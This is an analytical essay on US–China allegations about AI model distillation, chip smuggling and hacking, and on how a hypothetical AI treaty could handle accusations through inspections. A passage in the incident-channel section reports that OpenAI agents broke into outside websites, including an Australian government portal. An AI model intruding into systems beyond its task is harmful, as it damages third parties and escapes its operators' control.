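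Visits would help more with future disputes. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on voluntary measures to detect and deter very small tests (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026)). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Chinese observers at an experiment like this could confirm that it was not nuclear, and both countries could use the recordings to judge later suspicious tremors.

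## How credible are current US and Chinese allegations about AI?

The United States and China have no AI treaty in force, only a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, so their current allegations are about other rules. Washington accuses Chinese firms of breaking American companies' terms of use, taking intellectual property and evading American export controls. Beijing accuses the United States of hacking, and suspects that it could track or remotely switch off the chips it sells. China never accepted the American export rules, and its firms' contracts don't bind its government, so even proven American charges would be weak evidence about whether Beijing would keep a treaty. But the allegations show what evidence each government offers when it accuses the other over AI.

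### The American charges about copying

Most of the American charges concern *distillation*, in which a developer sends a more capable AI model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, distillation is not illegal and is common around the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

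In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April. In a memo to federal agencies, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He named no companies, but according to TechRadar, a State Department cable named the three firms that Anthropic had accused and asked American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with their counterparts.

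The most detailed charge came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, America's cyber-defence agency, jointly issued an advisory called *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused firms. The agencies said the six firms had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' bans on access from China.

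### What outsiders can confirm

There is little doubt that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American models, because some have published papers about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic version of this method in April 2025. These researchers had no reason to help Washington's case, so their papers are better evidence than an American statement.

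However, the papers don't confirm the fraudulent accounts, so outsiders depend on what American firms and agencies say they saw. Suppose one heavy user in 100 is collecting answers for a Chinese developer, and a firm's detection rule catches 95% of these users but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Only about a third of the flagged users would be collectors. If the firm also looked for shared payment details, and this cut the wrong flags to 0.1%, about 91% of the flagged users would be collectors. The agencies list similar registration and payment details among the warning signs, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the public doesn't know how often the firms' rules are wrong.

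Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions and got the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it would not have required a fraudulent account. These mistakes are weak evidence against the charge as a whole, but they are a good reason not to rely on any single detail.

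The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has shown how much of the progress came from distillation, so the US claim is still cheap talk.

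### What "awareness" would prove

American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word this way, their confidence that Beijing knew could be below the 75% that governments in the running example require for sanctions. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for the claim, and that knowing about an activity is different from directing it.

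Even proof that Beijing knew about the campaigns would be only weak evidence that it directed them. A government that had ordered them would certainly know, but one that hadn't might well know too, since Chinese researchers write openly about distillation. If an uninvolved government had an 80% chance of knowing, proof that Beijing knew would raise the probability of state direction from 10% to only about 12%.

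Reuters found official documents that encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through Chinese industry, but none that tell companies to distil American models. One source told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. If so, the regulator is now aware of the issue, but firms acting on state orders would have less need to ask.

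### Who supplied the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have a motive to accuse their Chinese competitors, because they would gain if Washington restricted those competitors, even if distillation had contributed little to the Chinese models. The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) notes that many companies prefer Chinese models to the more powerful but more expensive American ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI hold the best evidence, because the queries went to their own servers. Publishing the figures was also slightly embarrassing for Anthropic, since it showed that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its controls.

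American companies are divided on this. In July 2026, dozens of startups urged the Trump administration not to ban or severely restrict Chinese models. Customers who want cheap models also have a stake, so their doubts about the charge should be discounted as much as the developers' confidence in it.

The number of American accusers is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2024 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's systems, according to Just Security. Microsoft's and Anthropic's records come from different systems, so each adds evidence. But as with Colin Powell's four sources on Iraq's mobile laboratories, statements by the White House, the State Department and the three agencies add no further evidence if they all relied on the same records. The agencies may have had sources of their own. They describe, for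 example, how StepFun spread its requests across pools of employee accounts, which would be hard to work out from one American firm's records. But they don't say where they got this information.

### Accusations before summits

The April memo came shortly before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Reuters reporters Rozen and Vicens pointed out that the September advisory came as his administration prepared for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later that month. Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales on 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that both leaders were due to attend. A government that wanted leverage might choose such dates whether or not its charges were true.

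There are also innocent explanations. On 22 April, the day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to identify and sanction firms that copy American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Officials often have to settle their position on a dispute before their leaders discuss it. Washington had also raised distillation privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, which suggests that it wanted more than to embarrass Beijing.

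The timing could also be a coincidence, because the leaders met so often. In the nine months from March to November 2026, three one-month periods led up to a leaders' meeting, so a random date had a one-in-three chance of falling in one of them. Besides the memo, the advisory and the chip limits, Washington made at least two other prominent moves. Kratsios accused Moonshot in June of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions in July. If all five dates had been random, there would have been a 21% chance of at least three falling in the month before a summit.

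Even deliberate timing wouldn't reveal much about whether the charges are true, because an accuser with good evidence also wants leverage. Suppose a bad-faith accuser would choose the month before a summit 60% of the time and a sincere one 40%. An accusation in that month would raise the probability of bad faith from 0.20 to 0.27. In the running example, the probability of a violation after the accusation would be 0.24 instead of 0.28, which is still high enough to justify an inspection.

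Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) suggested that the memo could complicate Trump's trip. Taking that risk is a sign that the issue mattered to Washington, but it doesn't show that the charge was right, because a weak charge would have carried about the same risk.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but American officials and researchers allege that Chinese firms still get them. *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, cites an Epoch AI estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China by the end of 2025 despite the controls. The top of this range is more than five times the bottom, so outsiders have only a rough idea of how common smuggling is.

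Criminal charges are among the more credible allegations because defendants can challenge the evidence in court and prosecutors risk losing. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to the Romanian news report *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. The charges are also more credible because they embarrass an American company. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but Nvidia makes money from chip sales. A conviction would show that people broke American law, but it wouldn't show that Beijing had helped them.

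Finding Nvidia chips in China doesn't prove smuggling, because Washington licenses some sales. The Romanian report says that the Trump administration authorised almost 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of these companies are hard to identify. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, describes one Chinese firm, New Matrix. It passed an American security review before it could assemble Nvidia's H200 chips, but its listed address was an empty shell, and the building's managers had no record of the firm. The reporters could check this without help from Beijing or Washington because the firm had given an address.

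Remote use is even harder to judge. Until Washington changed the rules in November 2026, a company needed no export licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Singapore, and Chinese firms could rent computing power there. A Chinese firm could therefore legally train a model on chips it wasn't allowed to import. American authorities have investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illegally diverted chips to China. They put it on a trade blacklist in November, which is a government decision rather than a court verdict.

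Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their newest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. A model starts training with random numbers, and he says their pattern depends on the type of chip and leaves traces in the finished model. The four firms publish their models, so other researchers can test his claim by looking for the same traces.

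They would first need to try the method on models whose chips are known. If it made no mistakes on 50 such models, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Four wrong matches would then be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but the errors might not be independent. If chips that China may lawfully use generate random numbers in the same way, all four models would match for the same harmless reason. Even a correct match would identify the chip but not its location, so the firms could have rented it legally abroad.

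### Beijing's replies and its own charges

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry credited the country's AI progress to self-reliance. A government would say such things whether it was innocent or guilty, so these statements don't help an outsider judge the allegations.

The commerce ministry's reply was more informative. It called the charges groundless but also said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson did not specifically deny that the six firms had distilled American models. A ministry that was sure they hadn't would probably have said so, although this one may not have known. Chen and Li (2026) complain in the state-run *Global Times* article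 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. This goes too far, because the agencies named firms, models and methods, though they didn't publish records that would let others check the claims.

Beijing also accused American firms of distilling Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported on 27 July, four days after Bessent threatened sanctions. The ministry says that some American firms have disclosed the practice, which would make the charge easy to check. But it also says that China's open-source models are available to companies everywhere, so it isn't alleging that the Americans broke a rule. Like Russia's complaints about American missile launchers, the reply is mostly an argument about what should count as a violation, and it doesn't bear on whether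 Chinese firms used fraudulent accounts.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology, but it didn't identify the experts. A social media account linked to Chinese state television later made a similar claim, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

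Beijing's concern about Nvidia's H20 chips had some basis, because American lawmakers had called for tracking technology in exported chips. But Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it made the charge in the same month that Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales. Most importantly, China had the chips, so its engineers could take one apart, whereas an American official who suspects a hidden data centre needs someone to let inspectors in. Yet the regulator asked Nvidia for documents and presented no test results of its own. China might have wanted to keep a real flaw secret to study it, but until it presents test results, other governments have little reason to believe the charge.

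In January 2026 China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Chinese firms had ordered about two million of them for the year, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), so the restrictions were expensive for these firms. Beijing's willingness to impose that expense could be a sign of real fear about security. But observers also suggested that Beijing wanted to help domestic chipmakers or gain an advantage in trade talks, and either aim would be reason enough to impose it.

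Beijing's hacking charges are more plausible from the start. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of using 42 hacking tools to break into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Spying on foreign governments is the agency's job, so the charge was already likely to be true and the accusation adds little evidence. The ministry also had a reason to make the charge, because Washington often accuses China of hacking. If the ministry gave the tools to several foreign security firms, the firms could compare them with those used in earlier attacks, but they might still be unable to tell the agency's work from a good imitation.

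### Comparing the allegations

| Allegation | Accuser | Stake | Evidence shown | Who could check | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms distilled US models through fraudulent accounts | Anthropic, US agencies | Weaken competitors, protect the US lead | Counts, models and methods, but no records | An auditor with the US firms' records | Chinese papers confirm distillation, not the accounts |
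| Beijing probably knew | US agencies | Grounds for sanctions | None direct | Few people outside the Chinese government | Unsettled |
| Three people diverted servers to China | US prosecutors | Enforce export rules | Criminal charges | A court | Charges filed |
| Four Chinese firms trained on Blackwell chips | Will DePue | Attention for his discovery | An analysis of published models | Researchers with the same models | Unsettled |
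| US firms distilled Chinese models | China's commerce ministry | Deflect the US charge | A reference to the firms' own disclosures | Anyone, if the ministry named them | Plausible, but no rule broken |
| H20 chips may have backdoors | China's internet regulator | Promote Chinese chips | Unnamed US experts | Chinese engineers, independent laboratories | Nvidia denies it |
| The US hacked China's time service | China's security ministry | Answer US hacking charges | A description of the tools | Foreign security firms | Unsettled |

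The claims about Beijing's awareness and alleged backdoors in the H20 are closest to cheap talk, because the accusers have given others nothing to examine. The distillation charge and the Chinese hacking charge rest on partly disclosed evidence. A company's listed address and the analysis of published models work like tips, because others can check them.

Milder responses need less proof, as with inspections and sanctions in the running example. An American firm may need only its own records to block a suspicious account, but blacklisting a Chinese firm requires better evidence. Sanctions against the Chinese government would require evidence that it was involved, and the United States hasn't published any.

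American firms could make part of the distillation charge testable. The agencies already advise them to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A firm could instead give each suspicious group of accounts its own harmless pattern of answers and deposit a record with a neutral body. Researchers could then look for these patterns in the models that Chinese firms publish. A pattern that had spread through ordinary web pages should also turn up in models from other countries. Depositing the record first would stop the firm from finding odd similarities in a Chinese model and then claiming to have planted them.

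## How could a US–China AI agreement handle accusations?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Their agreements don't limit AI development or allow inspections of data centres, so a government that suspects the other of secretly building something dangerous has no agreed way to have its suspicion investigated. A treaty that limited AI would need a procedure for handling accusations, and both governments would have reasons to resist each step.

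### What the two governments have agreed

The two countries held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. They tried again on 20 September 2026, when Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit days later and added a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

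The two governments' accounts of the summit differ on terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A bigger problem is that it's unclear what would count as an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If it covered stolen models, Washington could fill a channel meant for emergencies with accusations of distillation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

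On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He also described a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

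Bessent added on television that the leaders had agreed AI should never take major military action by itself, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, what counts as a major action. Neither had announced another session of the AI dialogue by late November, though Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi would meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

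A notice sent through the incident channel would usually be about the sender's own systems, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government portal. If American agents got into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was, so Beijing could not learn from the statement alone whether it was true.

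Beijing could learn more from the timing of the notice. Suppose that half of these intrusions are deliberate, that governments report 60% of accidents before the victim notices, and that attackers give early notice of 10% of deliberate intrusions. Early notice would raise the probability of an accident from 0.50 to 0.86, and its absence would lower it to 0.31. Attackers might learn to give early notice as cover, so the victim would still want logs it could check.

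Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". No such treaty is being negotiated, so the rest of this section discusses a hypothetical one.

### Who could spot a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by a RAND-led team, describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical methods still need substantial research, while those that rely on people could start with little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on reports from spies and insiders, and on how its members judged accusations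 based on those reports.

The team suggests that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on Washington and Beijing to watch each other, because each has an interest in catching the other in a violation. But that interest also gives each a reason to accuse the other falsely.

Whistleblowers have less to gain than a rival government from harming the accused state, and a large project has many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If the state limited the secret to 20 vetted people, the chance would fall to 18% at the same rate. Automation will probably reduce the number of people an AI project needs, which would make violations easier to hide.

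To protect sources, the team proposes regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers. An employee could also check the employer's declarations on a computer while representatives of both sides stood where they couldn't see the screen. That way, the employer would not learn what the employee had looked at, and the verifiers would not see the code. Verifiers would pay rewards only for allegations they had independently confirmed, giving employees less reason to invent them.

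Suppliers are harder to protect. US agencies warned in an alert before the Miami summit that new Chinese regulations put companies at risk when they verify their supply chains, and could stop some managers from leaving China. Beijing replied that the rules target no particular country, according to Sky News Arabia. Washington has an interest in making the rules sound harsh, but if the warning is right, a firm that traced diverted chips could get into trouble for the kind of check that produces a useful tip.

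Researchers disagree about how much inspections can add. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, but the RAND-led team classifies inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement, its term for any method that a determined state could clearly get around.

The team adds that evading one detection method can expose a violator to another. For example, a state hiding a data centre under the sea might need one of the few companies that know how to build there, and that company's staff could tell inspectors. Their tip may be more useful than satellite images.

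### What a tip could lead inspectors to

Inspectors with an address could look for the equipment that any large data centre needs, as well as for the chips.

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A substation or power plant far too large for the building's stated use | Slowly, because removing it takes major work |
| Cooling | Pipes, chillers or water use that match heavy computing | Slowly, though the owner can shut it down |
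| Chips | The violation itself, and perhaps serial numbers that reveal the supplier | Within days, by lorry |
| Logs and training data | What the chips were doing | Within minutes |
| Staff and supplier records | Who built the site and who paid | When the state silences people or alters files |

Evaporative cooling uses about 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water an hour for each megawatt. A 10-megawatt site would use about 430,000 to 700,000 litres a day, which should appear in a water company's records. An operator can avoid this water use by installing chillers, but they need a lot of electricity. High water or electricity use doesn't prove a violation, because other industries also use both.

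The chips are the best evidence, but an owner can move them. A 10-megawatt site could hold roughly 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers if each held eight. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused can have about five days between the request for an inspection and the inspectors' entry. To clear the building in that time, the owner would have to remove about ten servers an hour, which seems feasible. Inspectors would then find an empty hall with a large power supply, much like a legal data centre whose machines hadn't arrived.

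A violator can simply wipe the logs at a hidden site. At a declared site, logs could reveal forbidden work run alongside permitted work, but they may also contain medical or classified data, so the RAND-led team suggests keeping them only briefly, perhaps for days. If a tip arrived two weeks after the alleged violation, even an honest operator would have deleted the logs. Storing them for longer would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so the obstacle is secrecy. One of the team's options is to keep only a random sample that the verifiers choose without seeing the contents.

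### If inspectors find only three violations in ten

The running example assumed that inspectors had a 70% chance of finding a real violation. Nobody has measured that chance for hidden data centres, but it could easily be lower if the violator can move the main evidence by lorry. The table shows what changes if the chance is 30% and the accuser is honest.

| | Inspectors find 70% | Inspectors find 30% |
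|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visit finds a violation | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Probability of a violation after an empty visit | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Share of all violations that tips and visits catch | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| A bond works if harassment is worth less than | 1.7 times the honest gain | 1.2 times the honest gain |

Even when inspectors find nothing, the accused is now more likely guilty than innocent. Of the 125 sites named in honest tips, 80 hold violations. Inspectors miss the violations at 56 of those 80, so 56 of the 101 visits that find nothing are to sites with violations. An innocent government would therefore gain little from allowing inspections.

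The bond also almost stops working, because an honest accuser would forfeit it 81% of the time and an accuser without grounds 97% of the time, which leaves them with nearly the same prospects. With the gains from the earlier example, the bond would have to be almost exactly 62 points, instead of anywhere between about 65 and 91, and no negotiator could set it that precisely.

Visits would also stop being worthwhile. If one find justifies at most five visits, each visit needs at least a 20% chance of success, and an honest tip gives inspectors a 19% chance.

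Whistleblowers, interviews and sensors would have to catch some of the violations that tips and visits miss. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement held only if monitoring detected at least 61% of attempts to cheat. If inspectors find 70% of violations, tips and visits together catch 56%, and the other methods need to catch only about a ninth of the rest. If inspectors find 30%, the other methods need to catch nearly half of what tips and visits miss.

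### A private question

Suppose American intelligence flags a Chinese warehouse as an undeclared data centre. (A Chinese accusation against an American site would follow the same steps.) The United States first privately asks China to account for large electricity users in the province, without naming the warehouse. The RAND-led team puts requests for clarification first among its responses to ambiguous evidence, and arms control scholars have long favoured permanent commissions to handle them.

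Before asking China about a suspected violation, the United States deposits a sealed copy of its evidence with the inspectorate. The United States then can't change its story to fit China's answer, and inspectors can later confirm that it had a real warning sign. In Morris's model, a sincere accuser needs this kind of proof.

Whether a visit is worthwhile could also depend on the accused government's answer. Suppose that an innocent government can document a convincing answer only 40% of the time, because secrecy prevents it in the other cases, and that a guilty one can fake one 20% of the time. After an honest flag, a convincing answer lowers the probability of a violation from 0.64 to 0.47, and a poor one raises it to 0.70. If inspectors find only 30% of violations, a visit is worthwhile only when that probability is at least 0.67, and so only after a poor answer.

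The gain from asking first is small, and delay can erase it. If the question gave China enough warning to cut the inspectors' chance of finding a violation from 30% to below 28%, a visit would not be justified even after a poor answer. The deadline for answering should therefore be short, like the 48 hours in the test-ban treaty.

Washington might object that any question warns a guilty government, and could point to how Syria cleaned up the al-Kibar site after it was bombed. Beijing might object that answering a question about a whole province would reveal too much about its industry. A narrower question would reveal less about Chinese industry, but it would also give a guilty government a better idea of what to hide.

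### The tip and the vote

If China's answer is poor, the United States gives the inspectorate the address of the suspected site, a description of what it expects inspectors to find, and a list of the signs it looked for but didn't find. The list prevents the United States from reporting only the incriminating signs.

Washington would worry that intelligence it gave inspectors would leak, since China is among the states best able to hack an inspectorate's computers. It would probably withhold some details, even though this would leave inspectors with a vaguer tip. Beijing would object that a body acting on American tips was serving American intelligence, and it could cite UNSCOM as a precedent.

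A neutral inspectorate would partly address that problem, but the RAND-led team warns that it might take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence. The team mentions a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

Voting on inspections is difficult in a two-party treaty, because if each side can block an inspection, neither will ever face one. A council that includes other states that host chips and cloud services could break the deadlock. Suppose it has 11 members: the two rivals, three supporters of each, and three undecided governments. If seven votes within 12 hours can stop an inspection, China must win over all three undecided governments to block a US request to inspect it. If an inspection needs six votes to start, the United States must persuade two of them when it has shown the council little evidence.

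The first rule suits this treaty better, provided members can block a request only for being frivolous or abusive. Each side could also have one challenge a year, which it would get back if inspectors found a violation.

Both governments have reasons to reject such a council. VOA reported that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Under this rule, foreign governments could let inspectors into American facilities over US objections. Many of the countries that make chips or host data centres are American allies, so China would want either a veto or a different list of members.

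### The inspection

How much inspectors need to see depends on what the treaty restricts. The RAND-led team points out that to enforce a limit on the computing power a state owns, verifiers only have to establish that it has no undeclared clusters, not what its chips compute. Inspectors could therefore leave every screen switched off while they count the chips, trace the power and cooling, and look for hidden rooms. A treaty that banned certain kinds of training would need much more intrusive visits, and even a few kilobytes of test results could leak an algorithm.

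The treaty could slow a clean-up by requiring access within a day of the inspectors' arrival and letting them check lorries leaving the site from the moment China receives the request.

Beijing could still say that the location and size of a military computing centre are themselves secret. It might also distrust the inspectors' instruments, given its suspicions about tracking technology in Nvidia's chips. The RAND-led team proposes that both sides vet the devices. Washington would have to persuade private companies to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold some of their most valuable secrets. It would fear theft even if the treaty kept Chinese nationals off the inspection team.

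If China refused entry, the earlier refusal rates for a site that holds secrets would raise the probability of a violation from 0.70 to 0.78, just above the 0.75 needed for sanctions. That figure is too high because the poor answer and the refusal are partly the same evidence, since the secrecy that led an innocent state to answer poorly would also lead it to refuse entry. The treaty could make refusal an offence of its own, which the RAND-led team mentions as an option. Governments could then penalise a refusal without claiming that it proved anything about the warehouse.

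### The report and the response

If inspectors find undeclared chips, they can simply report them. If they find none, the probability of a violation falls only from 0.70 to 0.62, and the condition of the building becomes important. Suppose half of the violators that escaped detection left an empty hall with heavy power and cooling, and 10% of innocent sites also had one. Finding such a hall would raise the probability to 0.89, and not finding one would lower it to 0.48. But if 40% of innocent sites had one, perhaps because companies were waiting for new chips, finding one would raise the probability only to 0.67. Inspectors would need to study ordinary data centres before the first accusation to learn how common such halls are.

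Beijing would reject any report that called it 62% likely to be guilty after a search that found nothing. The inspectorate could instead publish what it saw and how often it expects to miss a violation, and each government could weigh these alongside its own view of the accuser. Washington might object that publishing the miss rate would show violators how well their hiding methods worked.

The parties should agree in advance how to respond to each possible finding, since Baliga and colleagues find that such a commitment improves deterrence. A confirmed violation would bring the sanctions listed in the treaty. For an ambiguous finding, the RAND-led team suggests a closer investigation, then more intrusive checks, and then a partial penalty, so that a state can't commit a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. The team also mentions ordering the accused state to switch off its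 AI clusters during an investigation, which would stop a violation at a declared site but not at a hidden one.

The accuser should lose its bond only if inspectors clear the site. At the clearance rates in the earlier example, this rule raises the limit on the harasser's gain from 1.2 to 2.5 times the honest accuser's gain, and the new limit holds however rarely inspectors find real violations. But if inspectors wrongly cleared 30% of guilty sites, the limit would fall to 1.4 times.

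The whole procedure would take about a month if inspectors had the 25 days that the test-ban treaty allows for a report. In Gan's calibration, a country that resumes development in secret two years into a pause catches up in 5.74 months, so the procedure would use about a sixth of that time. Washington would probably insist on being free to restart its own programme before the report arrived. Beijing could insist on the same freedom, and an accusation would then give either side a convenient excuse to leave the treaty.

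China would also ask what it gained by complying, since the US tightened its chip limits days before the Shenzhen summit without waiting for an inspection. One possible reward is access to chips. The RAND-led team argues that checking how exported chips are used could replace blanket bans on selling them. But after the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, according to KJZZ.
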